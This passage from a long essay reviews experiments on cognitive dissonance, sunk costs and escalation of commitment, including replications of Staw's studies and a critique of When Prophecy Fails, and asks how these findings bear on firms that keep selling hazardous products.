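Students who argued for the increase shifted more than those who wrote the neutral essay, by 0.31 standard deviations, or about half a point on a nine-point scale. The results did not vary significantly between laboratories. The neutral group also moved by nearly half a point, perhaps because ratings that start close to the bottom of a scale have little room to fall. Most students who argued for the increase were still firmly against it afterwards.

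The cause of the extra shift is less clear. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the shift tends to support the theory's core hypothesis, that inconsistency changes attitudes. The students who wrote against their views also felt more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group, which Bem's account doesn't predict. But among those with high choice, the students who felt worst ended up least favourable to the increase. If discomfort had caused the shift, taking it into account should also have shrunk the gap between the high-choice essay group and the neutral group, but it didn't.

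These results don't rule out a role for discomfort. A student who hated the idea of higher fees might have found the essay painful and still not changed her mind. Another who did change her mind might have remembered less discomfort because the change had relieved it. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the experiment to study the role of feelings.

The students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments. Festinger and Carlsmith knew of this possibility from experiments by Irving Janis and Bert King, in which people who improvised a speech changed their opinions more than those who heard a speech or read one aloud. Vaidis and colleagues cannot exclude it either, because the students in their neutral group wrote about other subjects, so they neither contradicted themselves nor spent several minutes looking for reasons to raise fees.

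### Objections to the replication

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones pointed out that the low-choice group rated their freedom to refuse near the middle of the scale. If those students felt fairly free, they may have had enough dissonance to change their opinions, and the experiment would have had no real low-choice group. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They agreed that low-choice groups had usually felt less free in the past, but they found nine earlier studies in which such groups had felt even freer and researchers had still taken the results as support for the theory.

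The strength of the objection depends on how dissonance relates to choice, which theorists have never agreed on. If dissonance rises steadily with choice, a two-point gap in how free people felt should have produced some difference in their opinions. If people need only a modest sense of freedom to feel the full effect, both groups may have felt free enough.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student reported feeling, regardless of assigned group. Students who wrote against their views moved towards what they had written only if they reported high freedom. The theory predicts this result, but perceived freedom was not randomly assigned, so the analysis loses the main advantage of an experiment. Sleegers and colleagues replied that students with strong opinions may have felt less free and also been harder to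 move. They added that students who wrote the neutral essay showed the opposite relationship, which dissonance theory does not obviously explain.

Other critics blamed the study's conditions for its result. It took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, so students might have attributed their discomfort to masks and distancing, as Zanna and Cooper's students attributed theirs to the pill. Sleegers and colleagues answered that people were used to masks by then, and that such misattribution should also have removed the difference between the fee essays and the neutral essay. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested that a short unrelated task at the start had made the essay seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that, if so, dissonance would rarely occur in everyday life, since people are nearly always doing something else beforehand. This reply is relevant to companies, where a manager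 may read a worrying report between two other meetings.

The earlier evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues looked at 104 previous studies that used the essay task and varied choice, and found a median of 13.5 people per group. Zanna and Cooper's pill experiment had ten. A study needs 86 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.43 standard deviations, and none of these studies had that many. None had preregistered its analysis either. When samples are this small, significant results tend to exaggerate the true effect, and studies that found no effect may never have been published. Sleegers and colleagues claim to have shown that one of dissonance theory's main experimental methods is unreliable, but they don't claim to have refuted the theory.

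### Choices, initiations and the draft

In a 1956 experiment by Jack Brehm, women rated household products, chose one of two to keep, and then rated them all again. They rated the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. Dissonance theory explains this as a way to reduce the discomfort caused by the rejected product's good points and the chosen product's bad points. An executive who picks one chemical over another might likewise come to think better of the chosen chemical and worse of the rejected one.

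In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that such studies can produce this pattern even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a radio at 5 each, but ratings are imprecise, and her real liking is 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the radio. If an experimenter lets her choose one, she will take the toaster. When she rates them again, her ratings will on average be 5.5 for the toaster and 4.5 for the radio. The gap has grown from 0 to 1 because her choice revealed which product she already preferred.

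Chen and Risen confirmed the problem by having some people rate everything twice before choosing. The same gap appeared between the two ratings, before any choice could have caused it. Later researchers used this procedure as a control condition and subtracted the artefact to measure any remaining change. In 2021 Michal Enisman and colleagues combined 43 studies whose designs avoid the problem and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations.

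In 2010, Tali Sharot and colleagues used another way to prevent existing preferences from influencing the choice. They told people that they were choosing between two holiday destinations whose names appeared too briefly to read. In fact the screen showed only meaningless symbols, so the choice could not reveal a preference. People still gave higher ratings afterwards to the destination they had supposedly chosen, but not when a computer made the choice. Choosing seemed to matter here, unlike in the essay experiment, though a hypothetical holiday choice is very different from a decision about a factory.

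Some older studies involve more serious commitments. In a 1959 experiment, Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills found that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked its dull discussion more than women who had an easier entry. In 1974, Staw studied American students who had joined officer training when it offered a way to avoid the draft. A lottery then gave some of them numbers so high that the army would not have drafted them anyway. Among students who had already signed a binding contract, those with safe numbers came to like the training more than those who would otherwise have risked being drafted.

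Staw's study is closer than most to the situation of a firm with money sunk in a product, because the students could not take back their commitment and the original reason for it had disappeared. The lottery numbers were random, so earlier enthusiasm for the army probably doesn't explain the result. But this is a single study from the period before large samples and registered analyses, and it deserves the same caution as the others.

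### The flying-saucer group

The most famous example of people holding on to a belief that had required sacrifices comes from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, predicted that a great flood would come on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The three researchers and several paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucers came, the believers became more convinced and began to seek converts, which they had avoided before.

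In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, Kelly (2025) used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that this account is false. Martin's followers had been seeking converts for months. They had written to magazines, planned a book of her teachings and pressed their beliefs on visiting teenagers. After the prophecy failed, Martin recanted and the group soon broke up.

The researchers had also interfered. Members of the group regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, and he encouraged this. On the night the prophecy failed, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it, walked out and asked Charles Laughead, a doctor who had lost his job over the prophecy, to help him keep his faith. Laughead told him that he had cut all his ties, and added, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe." Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin produced the message that the group's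 goodness had prevented the flood only after this.

Laughead's words describe very well how a person can sacrifice too much for a belief to give it up. But he was trying to encourage a man he thought was wavering, and he had just admitted to struggling with his own faith in recent months. The speech is therefore poor evidence of how he would have reacted if Riecken had left him alone.

Researchers who studied other failed prophecies mostly did not find the surge in recruitment that Festinger's team described. Kelly cites a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm, and two studies of Jehovah's Witnesses who recruited less after a predicted date passed. Melton, in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued instead that such failures tend to strengthen religious groups. Kelly objects that two of Melton's five examples of survival fell apart at once and another lost many members. He adds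 that groups that survive are easier to study than groups that vanish. Histories of hazardous products may have the same bias, because a firm that quietly drops a dangerous product is less likely to end up in court and leave a public record.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas said that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Martin spent a long career channelling messages from extraterrestrials as "Sister Thedra". Melton's article opens with a warning of fires and floods credited to "Mrs. Keech, 1985", the name *When Prophecy Fails* used for her. She gave up a prediction for a specific date but kept the wider belief behind it. An executive could likewise accept that one study had found harm and remain convinced that the product was basically safe. Without a comparison,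 nobody can tell whether the failed prophecy deepened Martin's beliefs or simply did not end them.

A commenter on *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, suggested that Festinger's team were a better example of the theory than Martin's followers, since they promoted their prediction more vigorously after the evidence contradicted it. This would require the team to have believed the prediction, but Kelly argues that they knew their central claims were false, which would mean they were misleading others rather than themselves.

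### How much of the theory an account of firms needs

If defending a position makes it more believable to the person defending it, that may be enough to explain why people in a firm might underestimate a danger. The replication supports a small effect of this kind, whether it comes from discomfort or from thinking up arguments. The effect should apply most to people who compose the defence, such as press officers, lawyers and scientists who write rebuttals. They do this for years, rather than for five minutes as in the experiment, but Vaidis and colleagues measured opinions straight after the essay, so their results don't show whether the shift lasts or builds up.

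The self-justification account also holds that responsibility for the original decision contributes to the misjudgement. The replication does not support this claim, since students' attitudes changed as much when they were told to write the essay as when they agreed to write it. However, agreeing to write a short essay is a trivial responsibility compared with building a factory, and the studies of choices and the draft suggest that commitment sometimes matters.

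The explanation also affects what a firm should do about the problem. If people come to believe something by arguing for it, the firm could have its scientists write the case against the product as well. If they adopt the belief to escape discomfort, that exercise might only make them more defensive, and letting managers admit a mistake without losing their jobs could be more useful.

Experiments that use essays about tuition fees also leave out the harm to other people. Buttlar and colleagues recommend research on the "meat paradox", the conflict between caring about animals and eating them. They report that it has held up in a registered replication. People in this position can persuade themselves that the animals they eat do not really suffer. Like a manufacturer's staff, they benefit from harm to others, although they usually have much less money at stake.

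Small shifts in belief would change decisions only in close cases. In the earlier example of the firm with $800m sunk, managers who counted all the harm should have stopped if its probability exceeded 0.15. A manager whose estimate drifted from 0.17 to 0.14 would keep selling a product he would otherwise have withdrawn. One who began at 0.3 would need to halve his estimate to keep selling, which is a larger change than the students showed after arguing for higher fees for five minutes.

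## Experiments on escalation of commitment

Escalation experiments usually measure how people spend money, whereas the dissonance experiments measured opinions. Participants typically play an executive whose investment has gone badly and decide how much more to spend on it. The losses fall on the investor or the investor's own company, and no one else is harmed. The results can show whether people stay with a failing project because they chose it or have already spent a lot on it, but they are only indirect evidence about a firm whose product makes money and injures other people.

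### Staw's two divisions

In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 business students at the University of Illinois played a financial officer at a company with falling earnings. The company had an extra $10m for product development, which could go to either its consumer or its industrial division. Some students chose the division themselves and briefly explained why. Others read that another officer had already chosen.

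The students then saw five years of results. In one version, the division that had received the money returned to profit while the other kept declining. In the other, the funded division got worse and the unfunded one recovered. Finally, the students divided another $20m between the two divisions however they liked. Staw measured their commitment to the earlier decision by how much they gave the division that had received the first $10m.

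In Staw's experiment, students who had picked a division and seen it fail gave it about $13.1m of the $20m. Those whose choice had done well gave it about $9.2m. Students who had inherited the decision gave the division about $9.4m after bad results and $8.4m after good ones. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) estimates the overall effect of responsibility in Staw's data at 0.49 standard deviations and the effect of bad results at 0.55.

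Staw's interpretation rests on the combined effect of responsibility and bad results. Bad results raised the allocation by about $1.1m among students who had inherited the decision, and responsibility raised it by about $0.8m among students who saw good results. If the two effects simply added up, responsible students would have given a failing division about $10.3m, but they gave it nearly $3m more. Staw reasoned that they did so because only they had a mistake to defend.

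Giving money to the weaker division can be reasonable, since it may need the money more, and students who had inherited the original decision slightly favored that division. The evidence of bias is that students responsible for the decision gave the division much more than others who had seen the same figures. But the sums don't show what the students expected the money to achieve. A student who sincerely thought the division would recover could have given the same amount as one who didn't want to look foolish.

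### Money already spent

Every company in Staw's experiment had already spent $10m, so he could not tell whether the size of the investment mattered. Arkes and Blumer compared people who had spent money with people who had not. In their story about a plane invisible to radar, 41 of 48 students said they would spend the last $1m to finish the plane, although a rival was already selling a better one. Only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1m to develop such a plane from scratch.

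The two groups may have imagined different planes for their $1m, since one would have cost $10m in total and the other only $1m. Arkes and Blumer therefore ran another version in which starting from scratch cost $10m, and again 10 of 60 students agreed. They concluded that people had not rejected the $1m plane merely because it sounded cheap. But these students had to spend ten times as much as those who were finishing a project, which is a good reason to refuse. Neither comparison keeps both the finished plane and the remaining cost the same, so sunk costs may not explain all of the gap of nearly 70 percentage points.

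In another of their stories, Arkes and Blumer asked 61 students to imagine that they had bought a $100 ski trip to Michigan and a $50 trip to Wisconsin, expected to enjoy Wisconsin more, and then found that both were on the same weekend. They could not return or sell either ticket, and 33 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer told another 86 students that they had won a free trip and could choose between the same two destinations, worth the same amounts. Of these, 44 chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer used the comparison to test whether having one's own money at stake strengthens the effect, and drew no firm conclusion. But the comparison also casts doubt on the effect itself, because people who had spent nothing chose the more expensive trip about as often as people who had paid for it. Many of those who paid may simply have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip.

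Arkes and Blumer also ran an experiment with real customers. The first 60 people to buy season tickets at the Ohio University Theater in 1982 were charged the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8, at random. The researchers excluded six people who had bought tickets as couples and counted the others' colour-coded ticket stubs after each play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who had paid $13 and 3.29 for those who had paid $8. Over the last five plays, the three groups did not differ significantly.

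Since the discounts were assigned at random, the people who paid more probably did not like the theatre more to begin with. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, the differences in the first half of the season were barely significant, and only because Arkes and Blumer used one-sided tests. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if attendance depends on how much people have spent. If the effect was real, it had faded within about six months. The original price of a plant may therefore no longer affect the decisions of a chemical company that has owned it for 20 years.

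Arkes and Blumer thought that dissonance added little to an explanation of these results. They pointed out that people don't usually come to enjoy a bad investment, and suggested that people continue because stopping would feel wasteful. In one of their scenarios, you have two identical frozen dinners in the oven, one bought for $3 and the other for $5, and can eat only one. Most students had no preference, but 21 would eat the $5 dinner and only 2 the $3 dinner. Someone could choose the $5 dinner without believing that it tastes better. By the same reasoning, a manager could keep a factory open because closing it seemed wasteful, while knowing what its product did to people.

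A manager has usually spent both time and money on a product, and the two may not equally affect the decision to continue. In 2001 Dilip Soman found a weaker sunk-cost effect for time than for money. *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money* reports a registered replication with 821 Americans that again found a difference.

### Repeating Staw's experiment

Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, translated Staw's story into Polish and analysed the answers of 365 people. Participants gave more to a division that had done well than to one that had done badly, and whether they had chosen the division themselves made no difference. The study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect about half the size of Staw's. People who were good with numbers or inclined to reflect were no less likely to escalate, but hardly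 anyone escalated, so there was little escalation for these abilities to prevent.

Białek and colleagues considered whether participants had treated the other officer's decision as their own. In an experiment by Christopher Olivola, people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time and money into it. If participants had inherited a commitment in this way, they should all have favoured the failing division, but they did the opposite. Boredom is not a good explanation either, because only 40 participants took the easy option of splitting the money equally, and excluding them did not change the result.

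Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to explain it in writing. Białek and colleagues left this step out because it might help people remember the information, but the omission might matter. In the essay experiments, people who argued for a position moved slightly towards it. Staw's students may have become attached to the division they chose partly because they wrote in its favour. If so, his experiment measured the effect of arguing for a choice as well as of being responsible for it.

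Dhanda and colleagues stayed closer to the original and ran it with 400 people recruited online. They describe the result as partial support.

| Average given to the division first chosen, out of $20m | Staw (1976) | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose it, good results | $9.2m | $11.5m |
| Chose it, bad results | $13.1m | $8.4m |
| Inherited the choice, good results | $8.4m | $9.0m |
| Inherited the choice, bad results | $9.4m | $7.0m |

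People who had made the first choice gave the division about $1.9m more than people who had inherited it, a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, which is nearly as large as in Staw's data. But this time bad results reduced the allocation. People responsible for the first choice gave a failing division less than half of the money on average, so they were moving funds to the division that was doing better.

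Self-justification theory predicts that responsibility matters most after bad results, since people whose choice succeeded have nothing to justify. In Staw's experiment, responsibility added $3.6m after bad results and $0.8m after good ones. In the replication, it added $1.4m after bad results and $2.5m after good ones. With about 200 people in the groups that saw bad results, a difference of $1.4m is only just distinguishable from chance. Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a 2007 study by Wong and Kwong, in which people escalated more when they were responsible for a decision and might come to regret abandoning it. They did not find this effect.

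### People choose what they already like

The pattern in the replication is what one would expect if people who make a choice like what they chose. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2008), in *Preference-based escalation*, proposed this as a new interpretation of the responsibility effect. Suppose each person already prefers one of two divisions, and gives the division chosen earlier $12m if they prefer it and $8m if they don't. People who made the earlier choice themselves always picked the division they prefer, so they give it $12m. About half of those who inherit a choice get the division they would have picked, so on average they give it $10m. This produces a responsibility effect of $2m without any self-justification.

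This explanation accounts for the replication rather well, but not for Staw's original result, because it doesn't predict a larger gap after failure. For a firm with a hazardous product, it would mean that the managers who chose the product were optimistic about it from the start, and that choosing it had not affected their judgement. Replacing them might still help, since their successors would include some sceptics.

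Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured people's initial preferences and found that these accounted for the whole effect of responsibility on escalation. Few others have measured these preferences. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, found that responsibility increased escalation. Preferring the initial decision had only a small positive effect, which they considered too weak to explain the effect of responsibility.

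Sleesman and colleagues also compared studies in which participants made the first decision themselves with studies that assigned it to them, and found no difference in escalation. They took this as evidence against the preference explanation, because people should usually prefer an option they chose but often won't prefer one they were given. The result is also a difficulty for the self-justification explanation, because someone who only pretends to have made a bad decision has less to be ashamed of than someone who actually made it.

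The experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) tested both explanations with real money. In one, 49 people played 150 rounds of a simplified poker game against a computer for a bonus of up to €8.20. A first bet used 50 of the player's 150 points and revealed another card. A second bet used the remaining 100, and a win returned 300, so betting again was worthwhile on average if the chance of losing was below two thirds. In some rounds players decided on the first bet themselves, and in others a computer adviser decided for them. Players knew whether the adviser chose at random or followed the odds.

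Players were most likely to bet again when they had made the first bet themselves. They were less likely to do so when the adviser that followed the odds had made the first bet, even though they knew this adviser bet only on promising hands. Before the game, players had said which hands they would like to bet on, and responsibility for the first bet still affected their decisions after the researchers controlled for these preferences.

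That control may be too weak, so some of the apparent effect of responsibility could still be preference. Each preference was recorded as a single yes or no, and people who say yes to two hands may like one much more than the other. Betting on a hand reveals more about how much a player likes it, just as choosing a toaster over a radio revealed a preference that imprecise ratings had missed.

The players also sometimes gave up on hands they should have kept playing and sometimes stayed with hands they should have dropped. Making the first bet made them more persistent whatever the odds, which improved their decisions about good hands and worsened their decisions about bad ones. If managers behave in the same way, those who launched a product will resist false alarms about its safety as well as true ones. Whether the firm would do better with other managers in charge depends on how often the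 alarms are true.

### When the money is real

Most experiments on escalation use imaginary money. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022) gave participants a two-stage project with real payments. After an initial investment, participants decided whether to stop or pay more to finish the project. The researchers varied the size of the initial investment and whether the participant was responsible for it.

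The larger the initial investment, the less likely people were to continue, which is the reverse of the sunk-cost effect. The same participants showed the usual effect when they answered hypothetical questions, but even those who showed it strongly did the opposite with real money. Responsibility made no difference. People who particularly disliked waste did not react more strongly to what they had spent, which counts against Arkes and Blumer's explanation.

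Negrini and colleagues suggest that the participants were averse to risk and thought about the money in the experiment separately from the rest of their wealth. A participant who had already spent a lot would then be more careful, because she could less easily afford a loss. Suppose she starts with €20 and can finish a project by paying €4 for an even chance of getting €10 back, which gains her €1 on average. Suppose too that the value she puts on money is the square root of the amount she has in hand. If the first stage cost €4, she has €16 left. Stopping is worth 4 to her and continuing about 4.08, so she continues. If the first stage cost €16, she has €4 left. Stopping is worth 2 and continuing about 1.58, so she stops.

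A company that has borrowed heavily to build a plant may be in a similar position. Its sunk costs would discourage further spending on a failing product if that spending put the firm's remaining money at risk. With a hazardous product, however, the risky step is often to withdraw it and invest in an untested replacement, which a firm short of cash would be less willing to do. The same caution could therefore lead the firm to keep selling a dangerous but profitable product.

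The experiment's results also conflict with the idea that managers gamble to get back to even. Participants who were already losing money invested less, whereas under Whyte's application of prospect theory they should have taken more risks. In the poker experiments, however, players were more likely to bet again when the researchers described the outcomes as losses than when they described them as gains. People may respond differently to the language of loss than to an actual shortage of money.

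*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* also suggests why responsibility had no effect in the experiment by Negrini and colleagues. Participants did not know the cost of the first investment or its chance of success when they made it, so they may not have felt that a bad result reflected on them. This explanation is plausible, and it would matter for firms. An executive who approved a product in the 1930s, before anyone had tested it properly, could reasonably say he had no way of knowing it was dangerous. He would have less need to deny the danger than someone who had approved it after reading a warning.

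The poker game gives some support to both sides. Responsibility increased further betting, but in a version with up to five bets, players became less likely to continue as they placed more bets. However, each bet cost twice as much as the one before, which is reason enough to become more cautious.

If people respond differently to two versions of a hypothetical story, the difference between the versions affects what they consider sensible or what they think an executive would do. Students may believe that leaders should see things through, and answer as they think a leader would. But Negrini and colleagues found that hypothetical answers could mispredict even the direction of the same people's behaviour when they had something to lose. The size of the effect in a hypothetical task is therefore a poor guide to behaviour and a poor basis for comparing firms with students.

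The hypothetical experiments still have some value because executives mostly spend other people's money. The manager in the reputation model bore 1 per cent of the cost of a failing project through her shares, which makes her more like a student allocating an imaginary $20m than a participant who stands to take home less cash. But she also has a career at risk and may have spent years defending the project. Neither kind of experiment reproduces those pressures, so records of managers' decisions on real projects are a better guide.

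Adding harm to strangers would change both kinds of task. Participants who had to imagine customers dying might stop sooner than those who had to imagine poor earnings. They might also look harder for a reason to think the customers would be fine, and researchers would need to ask them about the danger to find out. Studies that measure beliefs this way belong to a separate line of research.

### Groups and reputations

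In 1984 Max Bazerman, Toni Giuliano and Alan Appelman gave individuals and groups an investment problem similar to Staw's. Both gave more to the failing division when they had made the original decision. *Escalation Of Commitment In Groups And The Moderating Effects Of Information Framing* (Rutledge, 1995) found the same with groups of three who played financial vice-presidents. Some groups read that they had recommended the project themselves, and others read that another team had. The effect of responsibility was stronger when Rutledge described the consequences as losses rather than savings.

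Sharing responsibility therefore doesn't seem to remove its effect. According to Kelly and Milkman, groups escalate less often than individuals but go further when they do, a difference that averages may conceal. Suppose 60 per cent of individuals escalate and give a failing division $14m, while the rest give it $6m. If only 40 per cent of groups escalate but they give it $18m, and the rest give it $6m, individuals and groups both average $10.8m. A firm run by committee would be more likely to drop a bad product early, but if the committee kept the product, it would give it more money than any single manager would.

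A group also provides an audience, and under the reputation model people should escalate less when nobody is watching. But Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022), in *Staying the course*, found that people were as likely to escalate in private as in public. They suggest that people may have internalised how others would judge them. If that is right, guaranteeing confidentiality would not be enough to get a manager to stop escalating.

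Dorison and colleagues also report that people who escalate are trusted and trustworthy. A firm may have good reason to promote such people, since colleagues and customers benefit from someone who keeps her commitments, but it could end up with a board that finds it unusually hard to withdraw a product.

### Getting people to stop

Teaching people about sunk costs is the most obvious remedy, but it seems to do little. Arkes and Blumer gave the ski-trip question to 61 economics students whose textbook and lectures had covered sunk costs that semester. Their professor handed out the questionnaire in class. A third of them chose the less enjoyable trip, apparently because it had cost more, compared with 36 per cent of psychology students who had never studied economics. However, people who won the trips for free also tended to prefer the more expensive one, so many of the economics students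 may not have been making a sunk-cost error that the lectures could correct.

In 1992, Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several other methods and found that three reduced escalation among business students. The first was making failure less threatening, so that a bad result did not seem to reflect on the student's ability. The second was setting a minimum target in advance and agreeing to change course if the project missed it. The third was judging students on how they made their decisions. Judging them on results tended to increase escalation, perhaps because they then had more to gain from rescuing the project.

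Judging managers on process may not reduce escalation, although it is popular advice. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* lists a 2021 replication by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, who followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could and did not find the effects. They tried again with a stronger version of the instructions and more participants, and still did not find them. They did not test the other two methods, so the evidence for those comes from the original experiment. Setting a minimum target has some further support from Hantula and Bragger, whose participants escalated less when they had a standard for judging ambiguous feedback.

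Another remedy is to bring in a new manager. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt tested this in a 2022 study, which FORRT lists as a mixed replication of Staw's work. They found no evidence of "temporal stability" in the first of their two experiments, so any benefit of changing the manager may not last. A plausible reason is that a new manager who approves another year of sales then has her own decision to justify.

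A successor may not be detached from her predecessor's decisions, even at the start. *Vicarious Entrapment* raises the possibility that a psychological connection to the previous decision-maker undermines the benefit of replacing him. A firm might therefore gain less by promoting the deputy of the executive who launched a product than by hiring an outsider.

All of these methods would need adjusting for a product that is both profitable and dangerous. A minimum sales target would never stop it, because the product would meet the target every year. Before the evidence arrived, the firm would instead have to set a limit on harm, such as a number of injuries or a result in an animal study that would end sales. It would also have to prevent managers from arguing afterwards that the injuries had another cause. Making failure less threatening is harder still. A company can promise not to punish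 a manager whose product loses money, but if the product has killed people, it can't promise that she won't feel guilty or that the victims won't sue.

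## Experiments on whether a stake changes judgements of risk

A manager who keeps a failing project going may have talked herself into a higher estimate of its chances of success, or she may know the odds and continue anyway. To find out which, experimenters have to ask for her estimate as well as her decision. The self-deception account of hazardous products holds only if the estimate changes.

### Estimates before and after a decision

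Arkes and Blumer found that students gave a nearly finished plane a better chance of success than one nobody had started, but they could not tell whether the higher estimate led to the decision to invest or followed from it. Arkes and Hutzel (2000) used the same story to investigate this in *The Role of Probability of Success Estimates in the Sunk Cost Effect*. They told some students that a marketing department with a good record put the plane's chance of success at 34 per cent. These students gave almost the same estimate whether or not the company had already spent most of the money. But 70 per cent would invest if the company had spent it, compared with 29 per cent if it had not. Among students given no forecast, the figures were 65 and 19 per cent.

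Holding the estimate of the plane's chances fixed therefore left the gap between the choices almost unchanged, so the gap does not seem to require a more optimistic view of those chances. Sunk cost may not explain the whole gap, because finishing a plane differs from starting one, as in the original version.

In a second experiment, Arkes and Hutzel asked some students to estimate the chance of success before deciding whether to invest, and others afterwards. The average estimate was 50 per cent among those asked before and 57 per cent among those asked afterwards. Arkes and Hutzel concluded that people decide to continue and then raise their estimate of the odds to justify the decision.

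Their results support this only in part. Students who decide to invest have a reason to raise their estimates and students who refuse have a reason to lower them, but the effect of timing did not differ significantly between the two groups. The size of the past investment also made no difference to the estimated chance that a fully funded plane would succeed, which was 69 per cent when the company had spent a tenth of its research money and 68 per cent when it had spent nine tenths. People were still much more likely to continue when the company had spent more. A reviewer suggested to Arkes and Hutzel that a project at an early stage leaves more time for a redesign, which would raise its chances. This may have hidden any inflation of the estimates caused by heavier spending.

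If people make estimates only to justify decisions they have already made, better estimates won't stop a bad project. Arkes and Hutzel give the example of the Tennessee–Tombigbee Waterway, an expensive canal in the American South that was supposed to carry coal. In 1981 Senator Percy of Illinois told the Senate that not one coal company was interested in using it, but his amendment to end the funding failed, though senators may have cared more about construction jobs than about coal.

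A belief that begins as an excuse could still do damage later. A firm repeatedly decides to keep selling a product, and managers may begin this year's decision with the estimate they adopted to justify last year's.

### Early beliefs about a new product

In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) studied senior executives responsible for an imaginary product launch that had gone wrong. Depending on the version of the experiment, between 45 and 100 per cent of them kept the product. When the researchers showed the financial information behind that decision to 20 academic experts, all 20 would have dropped the product.

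In *Stuck in the Past*, Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) used a similar case to separate the effect of having made a decision from the effect of having believed in it. Their 142 participants were MBA students, about a third of them mid-level managers on an executive course. In the case, a valve company could spend $2.5m on machinery and launch an improved emissions valve for large trucks. An analyst's report made the launch look profitable.

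One group decided whether to launch the valve. They knew that success would probably put them on the fast track to senior management, and anyone who chose to launch it became its brand manager. In the other group, the boss made the decision after asking participants for anonymous opinions about the valve's prospects. These participants then spent two imaginary years on a different project before returning to help review the launch.

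At the review, participants learned that the valve had won a smaller share of the market than expected because of a production problem that nobody could correct. The market had grown faster than expected, but growth affected the valve's profits much less than share did, and a new forecast showed that the company would do better to stop and sell the machinery. Biyalogorsky and colleagues excluded 12 people who had rejected the launch or whose own forecasts implied that they would have. Of the other 130, 68 chose to continue.

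Participants rated the valve's prospects before and after the bad news. Those who had been more optimistic at the start judged the disappointing market share more favourably, even after the researchers controlled for the share each person had expected. Participants also gave market share or growth more weight after good news about it and less after bad news, although the news had no bearing on how important either factor was.

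The participants also seem to have counted their early optimism twice in the final judgement. A manager can adjust her old overall opinion in light of the news, or form a new one from her revised views of market share, growth and competition. Either method is sound alone, but the participants apparently combined them, and both already included their original optimism.

The same mistake could greatly change a judgement about safety. Suppose a manager is 80 per cent sure that a chemical is safe, or odds of 4 to 1. A study then produces a result that is eight times as likely if the chemical is dangerous. Her odds should change to 4 to 8, a one in three chance that it is safe. If she counts her original confidence twice, she gets odds of 16 to 8 and still thinks it is probably safe.

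People who had launched the valve and people who had only given an opinion revised their beliefs in much the same way. Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that escalation comes from clinging to early beliefs and does not require responsibility for the decision. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues similarly argued that people stay with what they already preferred, but in Biyalogorsky's account the preference also distorts how people read later evidence. If the conclusion holds for hazardous products, a colleague who had always thought a chemical was safe but had no part in approving it would be as slow to see the danger as the executive who approved it.

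The conclusion that responsibility doesn't matter is stronger than the evidence for it. People who had made the launch decision had about 2.3 times the odds of continuing as those who hadn't, and 2.2 times after the researchers adjusted for final beliefs. The adjusted figure was no longer statistically significant, but mainly because it was less precise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 6. Responsibility may therefore have affected the choice directly, although the prospect of promotion could also explain the difference. Only 39 of the 130 people had not made the decision, so the study could also have missed a modest difference in how the groups revised their beliefs.

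Another difficulty is that participants gave their final ratings after deciding whether to continue, so some may have raised the ratings to justify that decision, as Arkes and Hutzel would expect. Biyalogorsky and colleagues considered a version of this objection and rejected it because people responsible for the launch did not revise their beliefs differently from people who were not. But both groups had just decided whether to continue, so both had a decision to justify.

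### Stopping rules and new managers

Boulding and colleagues tested five ways of getting executives to drop the failing product. Giving executives better information or asking them to choose their own stopping rule at launch did not help much, and some later ignored the rule they had chosen. Setting a rule for them in advance worked better, and bringing in a new manager to make the decision worked slightly better still. Neither reduced commitment to the level in the control group, where about a third of executives kept the product.

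If early beliefs are the problem, the new manager should be someone who has never formed an opinion of the product, which is another reason to prefer an outsider to a deputy.

A stopping rule can also make people more willing to continue. In *The goal is attainable*, Liang (2021) gave MBA students a version of the valve case in which market share fell to 23.75 per cent. Some of them read that the company required at least 25 per cent. Among students who had not been responsible for the launch, 69 per cent of those with the rule wanted to continue, compared with 36 per cent of those without it. Students with the rule seem to have judged the valve against this minimum, which it had only just missed, instead of the company's original, more ambitious target. They rated the result as less bad and the goal as more attainable. When Liang repeated the experiment with a minimum of 10 per cent and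 a result of 9.5 per cent, the figures were 56 per cent with the rule and 25 per cent without it.

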